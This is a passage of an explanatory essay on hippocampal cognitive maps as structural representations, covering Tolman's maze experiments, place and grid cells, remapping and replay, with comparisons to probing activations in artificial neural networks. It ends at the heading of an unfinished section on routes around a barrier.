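# Hippocampal cognitive maps as structural representations, and their analogues in neural networks

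## What are structural representations and cognitive maps?

A cognitive map is an internal structure that organises knowledge of how places or other items relate to one another, and that supports flexible behaviour such as taking a detour. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed the idea in 1948 to explain how rats learn mazes. Neuroscientists now associate cognitive maps chiefly with the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe of the mammalian brain, and with the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Philosophers treat the hippocampal map as a standard example of a structural representation, which is a set of internal states that represents part of the world by sharing its structure, roughly as a street plan represents a town. Researchers have also found map-like patterns inside artificial neural networks, including language models. It is an open question whether those patterns are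 about anything in the way a rat's map may be about its surroundings.

### Tolman's rats

Many psychologists of Tolman's time explained learning by connections between stimuli and responses. On this view, each sight, smell or pressure a rat meets in a maze triggers a movement, and practice strengthens the connections behind the movements that lead to food. Tolman compared this view to a telephone switchboard. He thought the rat's brain was more like a map room, where incoming signals are used to build a tentative map of routes and surroundings, which then determines what the rat does. *Re-charting Tolman's cognitive maps* recounts the usual history, in which his 1948 paper marked his break with behaviourism, the programme of explaining behaviour without appeal to inner mental states.

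Part of his evidence came from latent learning, which shows in behaviour only once the animal has a reason to use it. In an experiment that Hugh Blodgett published in 1929, rats ran a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, and its errors fell steadily. Another group found no food in the maze for six days and seemed to learn little. These rats found food on the seventh day, and their errors dropped sharply over the following days. Tolman and Charles Honzik got a similar result with a longer maze and food from the eleventh day. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. They then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse.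 The only reward during training had been a return to a cage with company, which was the same on both sides and so could not have created a preference for either.

These results show that rats learn about a maze without being rewarded for particular turns, but they don't show what form that knowledge takes. A rat could know that the left arm ends in food without knowing where the two arms are relative to each other. Tolman distinguished a narrow "strip map", which holds little more than a single path to the goal, from a comprehensive map of a wider area, and he saw that only a change in the surroundings would show which kind a rat had.

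The best-known attempt is the sunburst maze, which Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish described in 1946. They trained 56 rats to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow a roundabout path to a food box. Then they blocked the alley and surrounded the table with 18 straight paths. Path 6 ended a few inches from where the entrance to the box had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 per cent) took path 6, compared with about 8 per cent expected by chance. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the direction of the food and not merely the route to it.

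Most experiments have not supported that conclusion. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. The animals took the short cut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent they preferred a path right beside the blocked one, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. Critics have long attributed the original result to a lamp behind the food, the only light in the room, which the rats could simply have headed for. Yet when later experimenters moved the lamp, rats generally did not follow it, though people tested in virtual mazes did. The original scoring was also odd, because Tolman's team left out the six paths on the left, which were shorter, and counted the second choice of any rat that had taken one of them. Duvelle and Grieves find no single feature that explains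 why the original result differs from those of later studies. The sunburst result is therefore weak support for cognitive maps, but it still clearly illustrates how a map should let an animal choose sensibly among routes it has never taken.

### The hippocampus as the map

Tolman's map was a general way of thinking about what animals know, and it wasn't tied to a particular part of the brain. In 1978, the book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* placed it in the hippocampus. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps*, by Robins, Aronowitz and Stolk, points out that the book also took the word "map" much more literally than Tolman had, treating the hippocampal map as entirely spatial.

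In a summary of their own work, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) start with several findings that they wanted one theory to explain. The rat hippocampus contains neurons, now called place cells, that fire when the animal is in a particular place. A rhythm in the hippocampus's electrical activity accompanies certain kinds of movement. Animals with hippocampal damage seemed to lose the ability to learn places and the tendency to explore, and people with such damage have profound memory loss.

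On O'Keefe and Nadel's theory, a map is a set of representations of places, connected by rules that represent the distances and directions between them. A few stimuli in a distinctive arrangement are enough to identify a place, and most places offer many such arrangements, so losing any one landmark has little effect. The animal gets the distances and directions from its own movements as it explores. The map's frame of reference stays fixed as the animal moves. O'Keefe and Nadel give the example of someone walking round to the other side of a billiard table. The red ball, which was to the left of the blue one, is now to its right, but neither has moved relative to the table. They claimed that the hippocampus supplies a frame fixed to the environment, as the table is in this example, while other parts of the brain keep track of where things are relative to the eye, head or body.

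An animal can often manage without such a frame. Suppose a rat learns to find food in the right arm of a T-shaped maze. It may have learned to go to a certain place in the room, to turn right at the junction, or to approach some mark in the arm. All three habits produce the same behavior until the experimenter moves the starting arm to the opposite side of the crosspiece. A rat that learned the turn will still turn right and enter the wrong arm, while a rat that learned the place will now turn left.

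O'Keefe and Nadel used this contrast to predict how rats with hippocampal damage would perform. These rats should do badly on tasks that require knowledge of places, normally on tasks where a cue or a fixed turn is enough, and better than healthy rats on tasks where knowledge of places gets in the way. In one task of the last kind, a rat in a box with two compartments must keep shuttling back to the side where it recently received a shock. Healthy rats are reluctant to return to a dangerous place, and rats with hippocampal damage almost always learned the task faster than they did.

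The review acknowledges that most of the experiments it covers had no test like the rotated T-maze, so the strategy a task called for had to be inferred from studies of healthy animals. This left some room to count any failure as a failure of place learning. The faster learning in the shuttle box is harder to dismiss, because general damage to learning would have made the rats slower. The theory also extends beyond space, with the hypothesis that in humans one hemisphere holds spatial maps and the other holds maps of meaning that serve language.

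### Vehicles, contents and correspondence

When asking whether a hippocampal map represents anything, it helps to separate the map from what it is a map of. A *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing in a group of neurons. Its *content* is what it represents and how it represents things as being. Content makes error possible. For example, a road map that leaves out a bridge is wrong about the river, even if the paper it is printed on is undamaged.

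A *detector* is a state that is triggered by a certain condition and causes a certain response. For example, the metal strip in an old thermostat changes shape with room temperature, which switches the furnace on or off. Philosophers disagree about whether detectors have content. A map seems to differ from detectors because the relations between its parts matter, and the notion of structural correspondence makes this precise.

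Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation among some vehicles and H a relation among some things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between the two if and only if there is a function f that maps the vehicles onto the things, such that for any vehicles v1 and v2:

V(v1, v2) holds if and only if H(f(v1), f(v2)) holds.

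"Onto" means that each thing has at least one vehicle mapped to it, though two vehicles may map to the same thing. V and H need not be the same relation. Distance on a paper map stands for distance on the ground, but the definition requires only that the two relations have the same pattern, so neurons firing close together in time could correspond to places being close together in space.

Suppose a rat is on a straight track with three places. In its brain, cell A fires at the left end of the track, cell B in the middle and cell C at the right end. The function f maps each cell to the place where it fires. Two different cells stand in relation V if they tend to fire in close succession while the rat rests, and two places stand in relation H if they are next to each other on the track.

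| Two cells | Fire in close succession? | Their places | Next to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Left end and middle | Yes |
| B and C | Yes | Middle and right end | Yes |
| A and C | No | Left end and right end | No |

The answers agree in every row, so the correspondence holds. If A and C also fired in close succession, the answers in the last row would differ, and the correspondence would fail for that pair. Under a strict reading of the definition, the whole correspondence would then fail, but the cells can naturally be said to still match the track to some degree, and the argument below relies on degrees of correspondence.

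### Why correspondence comes cheap

A structural correspondence is not enough to make something a representation, because such correspondences are too easy to find. For example, we can assign one of three coins in a pocket to each place on the track, and call two coins "track-mates" exactly when their places are next to each other. The track-mate relation then corresponds perfectly to adjacency on the track, even though we haven't changed the coins in any way.

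The same construction works for any function f from some objects onto some things, and any relation H among those things. If we define V(v1, v2) as holding exactly when H(f(v1), f(v2)) holds, the formula is true by definition. The only requirement is that there must be enough objects. For example, three coins can be paired with three places in six ways, and 512 binary relations could hold among the places, since each of the nine ordered pairs is either in the relation or out of it. Every combination of a pairing and a relation yields a correspondence.

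Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces such worries back at least to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Max Newman. Artiga cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman for the related point that many things correspond in structure without representing each other. If correspondence were enough, almost anything would count as a representation. It would also have no definite content, since the same coins correspond equally well to three cities, three kings or three days of the week.

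Counting only real relations, and excluding artificial ones like "track-mate", does not fully solve the problem. The coins differ in weight, so "heavier than" is a real relation between them. If the coins are matched to positions on the track in order of weight, with the lightest at the left end and the heaviest at the right, then "heavier than" corresponds to "further right than", but the coins in the pocket are still not a map of the track.

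Even a very simple detector corresponds in structure to what it detects. Artiga describes an idealised cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a hunting bat's ultrasound arrives and is otherwise off. The cell fires, say, fifty times as fast when on as when off, and the pitch of ultrasound is many times that of ordinary noise, so a relation between the cell's states matches a relation between the sounds. The cricket needs the cell only to be on when a bat is near and off otherwise, so it has no use for this match.

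### Exploitation and how to test for it

Most accounts also require a system to *exploit* the structural correspondence, which means using it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. According to Williams, defenders of structural representation broadly agree on this condition but differ over the details.

For example, suppose the rat is at the left end of the track and wants food at the right end. Activity in its brain starts at cell A and spreads from each cell to those that fire in close succession with it, until it reaches C. The rat then visits the places in the order their cells fired. The plan goes through the middle because the links go through B, and it works because the links match the track. By contrast, nothing in the pocket responds to whether two coins are track-mates.

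Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, turn this idea into a causal claim. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one variable causes another if, in suitable circumstances, intervening on the first alone would change the second. Their first variable is how closely the vehicles match their target, and their second is how successful the system is at the task. If the system exploits the correspondence, weakening the match should reduce success and strengthening it should increase success. They imagine testing this by putting the rat in a familiar maze and distorting the pattern of joint firing among its place cells. The more the pattern departs from the layout of the maze, the worse the rat should be at finding food.

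Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the cells alone determine how the rat acts but not whether it succeeds, which also depends on how well they correspond to the maze. This is their reply to the objection that the cells cause the behaviour and the correspondence plays no causal role of its own, because it can be changed only by changing the cells or the maze. In the toy track example, adding a link between A and C in the brain makes a rat at the left end look for a direct route to the right end that does not exist. If the track is bent into a ring so that its ends meet, the same link gives the rat the shortest route, which takes one step instead of two. The match between brain and track explains why the same change harms the rat in one setting and helps it in the other.

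The test also rules out the coins. Two coins are by definition track-mates whenever their places are neighbours, so no change to the coins could weaken that correspondence or show that anything depends on it.

The test has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. A map that copied every detail would take a lot of time and resources to use, and one that fitted past experience too closely would predict badly, so beyond some point a closer match stops increasing success. A drop in success after distorting the map is therefore usually better evidence than the lack of a gain after improving it.

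The same reasoning separates maps from detectors, at least in clear cases. The possible shapes of a thermostat's strip are ordered, as temperatures are, and some philosophers have concluded that the thermostat exploits a correspondence too. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski ask what would happen if the strip's shape at 33 degrees were more like its shape at 17 than its shape at 34. The room would stay just as comfortable as long as 33 degrees still produced that shape and the shape still set the furnace correctly. Unlike the rat, whose success depends on the links between its cells, the thermostat can succeed without the ordering.

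### Artificial neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number called its activation. A typical unit computes its activation by multiplying the activations of units in the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adding up the results and passing the sum through a fixed function.

The activations of a layer's n units at one moment form a list of n numbers, the *activation vector*, which marks a point in n-dimensional space. The distances and directions between points provide many candidates for the relation V. In language models, for example, the points for "town" and "city" tend to lie close together and some way from the points for "income" and "payment", as Williams describes.

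*Training* sets the weights. The network produces an output, and a procedure measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions, the network does its task well. This process, rather than a programmer, produces the network's internal codes. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text.

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps an activation vector for each position in a sequence, such as each word or part of a word. It updates each vector by self-attention, which brings in information from other positions according to their relevance. Self-attention alone ignores order, so designers typically add a *position encoding*, a signal that marks where each item is in the sequence.

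Researchers look for structure in these vectors with *probes*, which are simple models trained to estimate some quantity, such as the date of an event, from a network's activations. A linear probe estimates the quantity as w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, and the vector w and the number b are learned in training. If the estimates are accurate for cases outside the probe's training data, the activations carry the information in a form that is easy to extract. This does not show that the network uses the information, just as working out a rat's position from its neurons does not show that the rat uses them to navigate.

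Researchers test for use with *interventions*. They change h, let the rest of the network run and observe the output. If the output changes, the vehicle affects what the network does. For Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, exploitation also requires that the network's success at its task rise and fall with how well its activations match the structure.

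## How does the activity of place and grid cells correspond to space?

Place cells that fire in nearby places tend to fire at about the same time. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at many places that together form a triangular lattice, and groups of them shift their activity in a regular way as the animal moves. The structural correspondence for place cells is mostly to which places are near each other, while for grid cells it is to the distance and direction from one place to another. Neither correspondence is perfect, and place cells have to form a new one in each environment.

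### The first place cells

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, reported the first place cells. They used a small device fixed to each rat's skull to lower fine electrodes into the hippocampus and record spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. The rat walked, ate, groomed and slept on a 24 by 36 centimetre platform. A white curtain enclosed three sides, and the fourth gave a view of the laboratory. The experimenters also exposed the rats to clicks, moving lights, odours and touches.

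O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded 76 units in 23 rats. A unit is a series of spikes that appears to come from one neuron. Only eight units responded solely or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing in a particular direction. Another 21 followed the rat's movements, 14 followed its arousal or attention, and two were related to what it expected. The remaining 31 showed no clear or consistent pattern. The clearest of the eight fired when an experimenter lightly restrained the rat at two neighbouring positions. It did not fire when the rat sat there unrestrained, and it responded weakly or not at all to the same restraint elsewhere. This was little evidence for a theory of the hippocampus, and O'Keefe and Dostrovsky called it preliminary.

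In a 1976 follow-up, O'Keefe recorded units in rats as they searched a maze for rewards. *Teaching Principles of Place Cells* (Sane, 2021) describes how he sorted them into "place" units, whose firing depended on where the rat was, "displace" units, whose firing depended on how it moved, and others that fitted neither description. Six of the place units were "misplace" units, which fired most when the rat sniffed at something new in the unit's preferred place or found something missing there.

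None of the simpler explanations O'Keefe considered fitted all the place units. These were that the units responded to a single sight or smell, to a cue met during a certain behaviour, or to a series of stimuli that the rat had learned to link with reward. Some units fired during a behaviour in one part of the maze but not during the same behaviour elsewhere, and some fired where there was no reward. Later experimenters found place cells firing in blind rats and in sighted rats in the dark. O'Keefe and Nadel describe recordings from a T-maze with only four cues to location. When the experimenters removed some of the cues, certain place cells fired less in their usual place and others fired more. A place cell therefore seems to combine several sources of information, and it can keep firing after losing one.

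The area in which a place cell fires is its *place field*. Outside the field, the cell typically fires less than once a second, but inside it the rate can exceed 100 spikes a second. In a small enclosure, most place cells have one or a few fields. According to *Hippocampal Neurophysiology in the Behaving Animal* (O'Keefe, 2007), place cells fire whichever way the animal faces in an open area, but become sensitive to direction where the surroundings restrict its movements. A cell that fires only on the outward run along a track corresponds to a stage of a journey, not just a place.

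### Which relation among cells matches nearness

A set of place fields maps cells to places, but a structural correspondence also needs a relation among the cells. One candidate is their position in the brain. In much of the visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so the tissue forms a distorted map of that field. The hippocampus has no such general layout, and two cells side by side may have fields at opposite ends of a room. Sane says that neighbouring units in O'Keefe's 1976 recordings often had adjacent fields, but later research has not confirmed this as a general rule.

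The relation that does match nearness is co-activation, the tendency of two cells to fire at about the same time. Suppose that each cell's firing rate falls away from the centre of its field in a bell curve with standard deviation w, and that the rat spends equal time everywhere. Multiplying the two cells' rates at each place and averaging over all places gives a measure of their co-activation, which is proportional to

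exp(−d² / 4w²),

where d is the distance between the centres of the two fields. The measure falls steadily as d grows, so ranking pairs of cells by co-activation gives the same order as ranking them by the nearness of their fields. Real fields differ in size and shape, which makes the match approximate.

Co-activation also reflects distance only over short ranges. If w is 10 centimetres, two cells with fields 10 centimetres apart have 78 per cent of the maximum co-activation. This drops to 37 per cent at 20 centimetres, 2 per cent at 40 and about 0.01 per cent at 60. Two cells almost never fire together whether their fields are 60 centimetres or two metres apart, so co-activation does not show which pair is closer. Only chains of overlapping fields connect distant places, as cell B connected cells A and C in the earlier three-place track example.

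Many fields overlap at any one spot, which allows an experimenter to estimate the rat's position from the joint activity of many cells. The experimenter first measures each cell's average firing at every place. Then, for a short stretch of time, the experimenter calculates how likely the observed spikes would be at each place. If the cells fire independently and their spikes are random around the average (a Poisson distribution), and if all places are equally likely to begin with, the probability of a place is proportional to the product, over all cells, of

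rⁿ e⁻ʳ,

where r is the number of spikes expected from the cell at that place and n is the number observed.

Suppose each cell on the three-place track fires an average of four spikes at its own place, one at the next place and 0.1 two places away. If A fires once, B three times and C twice, the formula gives a probability of 94 per cent for the middle, 6 per cent for the right end and 0.1 per cent for the left. In 1993, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from between 73 and 148 hippocampal neurons at once and could accurately follow a rat's movements from their firing.

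### Grid cells as a measure of distance

Grid cells may supply the long-range distances that co-activation among place cells leaves out. Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn, Sturla Molden, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser described these cells in 2005, after recording from the entorhinal cortex of rats in a larger enclosure than they had used before. They marked the rat's position each time a given cell fired, and the marks formed clusters at the corners of equilateral triangles covering the whole floor. The pattern persisted in darkness. When the experimenters moved a card around the enclosure wall, the pattern rotated by the same amount.

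*Hexagons all the way down* (2025) uses a standard idealisation in which a grid cell's firing is a sum of three waves. With the maximum firing rate set to 1, the rate at position x is

g(x) = (2/9) × [3/2 + cos(k₁·(x − x₀)) + cos(k₂·(x − x₀)) + cos(k₃·(x − x₀))].

Here x₀ is one of the places where the cell fires most, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are arrows of equal length that point in directions 60 degrees apart. Each cosine alone would produce parallel stripes of high and low firing across the floor. Where the crests of all three sets of stripes cross, the cosines add up to 3 and the rate is 1. Their lowest possible sum is −3/2, which gives a rate of 0. For firing peaks a distance s apart, each arrow has length 4π/(√3 s), and the stripes are about 0.87s apart. For example, a grid with peaks every 50 centimetres comes from stripes about 43 centimetres apart.

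Grid cells form groups called *modules*. The cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation but differ in x₀, so their lattices are shifted copies of one another. Hafting and colleagues measured spacings of 39 to 73 centimetres in the top quarter of the region. In later recordings from rats on an 18-metre track, spacings ranged from about 25 centimetres to about three metres.

A single grid cell gives little information about position because it fires the same way at every peak. The activity of the whole module shows where the animal is within one repeating tile of the lattice, but not which tile it is in. Several modules with different spacings can together identify the tile.

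### Adding a step to a position

In a simplified one-dimensional example, a track has 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and three modules of grid cells have firing patterns that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions. The first module has three cells. One fires at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, another at 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the third at 2, 5, 8 and so on. Which cell is active therefore gives the remainder when the position is divided by 3. The other two modules, with four and five cells, work the same way. Position 37 leaves remainders of 1, 1 and 2, so its code is (1, 1, 2). Because no two of the periods share a factor greater than 1, all 60 positions have different codes. Twelve cells are therefore enough to distinguish 60 positions, which would take 60 cells if each fired at only one position.

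If the animal now moves eight positions forward, each module advances by the remainder when 8 is divided by its period. These remainders are 2, 0 and 3. A module starts again from zero when it reaches its period.

| Module's period | Code for position 37 | Code for a step of 8 | Sum | Sum after wrapping round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

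The result, (0, 1, 0), is the code for position 45. No module needed information from the other modules or about the animal's position on the track. Tracking position like this, by adding up one's own movements, is called *path integration*.

The same arithmetic can find the step between two positions. Subtracting the code for 37 from the code for 45 gives (2, 0, 3), the code for a step of 8. In *How to build a cognitive map*, Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues (2022) point out that subtracting codes of this kind can give a direct route. If each place had its own label, as with place cells, finding the route would require a search from neighbour to neighbour.

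This correspondence is richer than one based on nearness. For each step d, let H hold between two places when the second lies d beyond the first, and let V hold between two patterns of activity when adding the code for d to the first gives the second. If position 59 leads back to 0, V and H match for every step, and steps combine in the same way among patterns as among places. However, a small error in the code can produce a large error in position. If the module with period 3 slips by one, the code for 37 becomes (2, 1, 2), which is the code for position 17.

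Real modules have continuous two-dimensional phases instead of whole-number remainders, but they face a similar problem because small errors in judging movement build up. Landmarks could correct these errors, and the card experiment shows that landmarks do control the lattice. Three findings support the idea that the entorhinal cortex performs path integration: grids persist in the dark, the region contains cells that respond to the direction of the animal's head, and simulated grid networks path-integrate accurately. It is uncertain how much the entorhinal cortex matters for path integration outside rodents, since people seem able to path-integrate without it.

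### The shape of grid-cell activity

In the one-dimensional example, the states of a module form a ring, because the last state leads back to the first. In two dimensions, a module's activity repeats in two directions, so the lattice can be divided into identical parallelogram tiles. When an animal reaches one edge of a tile, the module is in the same state as at the matching point on the opposite edge. Joining both pairs of opposite edges turns the tile into a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut.

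Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for a torus in recordings of hundreds of grid cells. They treated the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each cell. They then used persistent homology, a method for finding the loops and cavities in a cloud of points that persist over a wide range of scales. The activity of single modules had two independent loops and one cavity, as a torus does. As the rat moved around the enclosure, the point moved across the torus to match. The torus was also present during sleep.

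This matters for the worry that correspondences are too easy to construct. The "track-mate" relation among coins existed only because somebody looked at the track and defined it. Gardner and colleagues found the torus from the cells' activity without using the rat's position, so the relations among these vehicles don't depend on how an observer labels them.

*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports that grid cell activity also formed a two-dimensional torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still, even though they could move only forwards or backwards along a virtual track. Changing the display's contrast, or how far the track moved for each turn of the wheel, changed which point on the torus corresponded to each point on the track, but the activity still formed a torus.

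The cause of the torus in the data is somewhat uncertain. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, shifted the recorded spikes in time by random amounts. Shifts of around 100 milliseconds made little difference. Larger shifts, up to about 500 milliseconds, destroyed the torus but left the lattice in each cell's firing map largely intact. They conclude that rhythms in the cells' firing play a key part, so a set of hexagonal firing maps does not guarantee a torus.

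### A new correspondence for each environment

When a rat enters a sufficiently different environment, some place cells fall silent, others start to fire and the rest move their fields, a change called *remapping*. O'Keefe writes that a cell's preferred locations in two dissimilar environments are unrelated. If cells A, B and C fire in that order along one track, C might fire at the left end of another, A at the right end and B not at all. After smaller changes to the surroundings, the cells may keep their fields and change only how strongly they fire.

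Because place cells remap between environments, a place cell has no fixed place that it could stand for. The function f, which maps vehicles to things in the definition of structural correspondence, therefore has to be given separately for each environment. On the usual view of remapping, which cells fire together also changes, so the hippocampus builds a new correspondence each time from the same cells. If the map has content, the content of a spike from cell A depends on which map is in use.

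This also suggests how a map could be wrong. According to O'Keefe, place cells at first fire the same way in similar environments, but can come to fire differently in them after repeated visits. Until then, a rat in a second, similar room has the activity pattern that belongs to the first.

Some recent evidence suggests that part of the hippocampus's internal structure survives remapping, contrary to the usual view. When researchers measure firing over fractions of a second, pairs of place cells that fire together in one environment also tend to do so in another, even though their fields have moved. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, a neural network model of the region, also predicts that some of this structure survives.

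It is well established that grid cells keep their spacing in a new environment and that neighbouring cells keep their offsets from one another. The lattices shift and rotate together. In the earlier example, position 0 has moved to a new spot, but a step of 8 still has the code (2, 0, 3), so only the alignment with the new surroundings has to be found.

### Map-like codes for things other than places

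Dmitriy Aronov, Rhino Nevers and David Tank trained rats to raise the pitch of a tone with a joystick and let go when the pitch reached a target range. In 2017, they reported that cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, much as place cells fire at particular locations. Some of these cells behaved as place cells or grid cells when the rats explored an enclosure. Whittington and colleagues take this as a sign that the spatial map is one instance of a more general way of coding relationships.

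O'Keefe and Krupic (2021) disagree, arguing in *Do Hippocampal Pyramidal Cells Respond to Nonspatial Stimuli?* that apparent responses to tones, odours or objects are usually responses to a feature in a particular place. The first place cell found, for example, fired only when the animal was touched in a certain location. Such a cell will look non-spatial if the experimenter presents the feature in only one location, as in the tone experiment. In the studies they reviewed that tested for this, hippocampal responses almost always depended on location. They also list a few exceptions, including some cells that responded to an odour wherever it was.

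The objection is serious for the claim that the hippocampus codes pitch independently of space, but it weakens the idea of a structural correspondence with pitch less. Even if the cells would fire only in that one apparatus, their order along the scale still matched the order of the tones while the rat was there.

The evidence from people is much weaker. It comes mainly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen and combines the activity of many thousands of neurons in each reading, so it cannot show a single cell firing at the corners of triangles. Researchers instead use an indirect test. The peaks of a triangular lattice line up along six directions, 60 degrees apart, and researchers check whether the signal differs slightly when a person moves along one of these directions rather than between them.

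Experimenters have reported this six-fold pattern when people move through abstract spaces. In one space, the two dimensions were the lengths of a cartoon bird's neck and legs, so gradually changing the bird's shape was equivalent to moving in a particular direction. Whittington and colleagues also cite studies with odours and social hierarchies. Grid cells might produce this pattern, but other groups of direction-sensitive cells could in principle produce it too. More importantly here, the pattern doesn't reveal which cells correspond to which birds or people. By contrast, researchers have recorded grid-like firing in single human neurons during movement through virtual space.

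### Where the correspondence breaks down

The formula for grid cells describes a perfect lattice, but real lattices are distorted by their surroundings. When experimenters change the size of a familiar enclosure, the lattice stretches or shrinks with it. The lattice also expands temporarily in a new environment and loses its symmetry in a trapezium-shaped enclosure. Rolls (2026), in *Hippocampal Revolutions*, notes that the hexagonal pattern breaks down in a hairpin maze, where the rat runs up one corridor and down the next. In a distorted lattice, the same change in activity corresponds to different distances in different parts of the room. One could say that the cells misrepresent distance, or that they represent something else, such as position relative to the walls. Recordings of firing alone can't determine which description is correct.

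The lattice also does not extend neatly into three dimensions. In 2021, Gily Ginosar and colleagues reported that the firing fields of grid cells in flying bats were a typical distance from their neighbours but did not form an overall lattice. Roddy Grieves and colleagues found irregularly scattered fields in rats that climbed through a three-dimensional frame. The arithmetic in the one-dimensional example depends on a repeating pattern, so it is unclear whether these animals could use grid cells in the same way to calculate routes through three-dimensional space.

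Place cells do not seem to encode which places are connected. Two spots on either side of a locked door are close together, but an animal cannot walk directly from one to the other. *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* (Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, 2021) tested which of these facts place cells reflect. Five rats moved between four identical boxes, arranged in a square, by pushing through swinging doors. After two sessions with every door unlocked, the experimenters either locked one door completely or locked all the doors in one direction.

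Within the first quarter of a session, the rats were clearly pushing less on the locked sides, but their place cells did not change to match. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells in the tests with one closed door and 161 in the tests with one-way doors. The cells' firing maps changed no more between an unlocked and a locked session than between two unlocked ones. Of 56 cells with fields near a closed door, only three changed in a way that could have reflected the lock. Yet the cells did distinguish the four boxes, even though the boxes had the same shape.

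So the firing of these cells reflected where places were, but not which places the rat could reach from them. This difference could not appear on the three-place track, where neighbouring places were always connected. The rats clearly knew about the doors, and Duvelle and colleagues suggest that other brain regions or mechanisms hold that knowledge. They looked for explicit changes in where and how strongly the cells fired, so the timing of the cells' joint firing could still carry some of the knowledge.

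Most of this evidence comes from rodents, and Rolls argues that the primate hippocampus works differently. In monkeys, he holds, many of the cells respond to the location the animal is looking at, wherever it is standing. An animal's position, gaze and head direction normally change together, so an experiment has to separate them. Rolls and O'Mara (1995), in *View-Responsive Neurons in the Primate Hippocampal Complex*, did this by moving macaques around a two-metre cube on a robot or a wheeled platform. In later experiments, Rolls and his colleagues let macaques walk freely and stopped them at chosen spots to test where they were looking. Half a second of firing from one cell carried 0.217 bits of information about the location in view, but only 0.001 bits about the monkey's own place. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

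Rolls accepts that a few of the monkey cells responded to the animal's own place. Other laboratories have since reported responses to viewed locations in macaques, marmosets and people. These responses are still spatial, but they correspond to places the animal looks at rather than places it occupies. A cell can fire for the same spot on a wall when the monkey sees it from different parts of the room. In the dark, with curtains hiding the room, some of the cells continued for a few minutes to fire when the monkey turned its eyes towards the right spot. Rolls also thinks that the primate hippocampus mainly stores memories of particular events, such as where a certain object was. If he is right, an account of how place cells help a rat navigate would not carry over directly to people.

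## Does the animal use this correspondence to find its way?

The animal probably does use this correspondence, although the evidence is better for some parts of the claim than for others. In recordings, place cells often fire in the order of a route the animal is about to take, and these sequences change when an experimenter moves a barrier. Artificially activating place cells also changes a mouse's behaviour. It is harder to show that the relations among the cells guide behaviour, as they must if the animal is exploiting a structural correspondence. In the closest experiments, researchers disrupted the order in which place cells fired while leaving each cell's place field intact, and rats became worse at learning to find their way. Nobody seems to have replaced the correct relations with a specific set of wrong ones to see whether the animal makes the corresponding mistake.

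### Firing in the order of a route

When a rat rests or pauses, its hippocampus produces brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. During some of them, place cells fire in the order of a path through the environment, much faster than the rat could run it. Neuroscientists call this *replay*, even though the rat may never have taken that path. For example, while a rat eats at the left end of the three-place track, cells A, B and C might fire in that order within a tenth of a second.

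Something similar happens while the rat moves, when the hippocampus has a strong rhythm of about eight cycles a second, called theta. Within each cycle, cells tend to fire in a *theta sequence*: first those with fields just behind the rat, then those for its current position, then those for places just ahead.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tested whether replay is related to where a rat goes next. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed in one place all day and moved the next day. The unpredictable well was different on each of the first 19 trials of a day, so each of those trips home was a new combination of start and goal.

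The experimenters recorded between 103 and 250 cells at once and estimated which position their firing corresponded to. They found between 144 and 373 replayed paths per session. The paths lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. When the rat was away from home, more of these paths ended at the home well than at any other. The paths also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. The direction the rat was facing did not explain the match. When the rat next went somewhere other than home, the replayed paths tended to go that way too, and the home well appeared in them less often.

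The match was far from perfect. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* reports that the rats sometimes took a different route to the same place, or followed the replayed path for a while and then left it. A few routes did not overlap with the replayed path at all.

Replays may also match the rat's future path partly for a simpler reason. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that after a rat stopped moving, replays tended not to retrace the path it had just taken. If rats also seldom retrace their paths, replays will resemble their future paths more than their past ones, whether or not the rats use the replays to navigate. This would not by itself explain why so many replays ended at the home well.

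### Routes around a barrier

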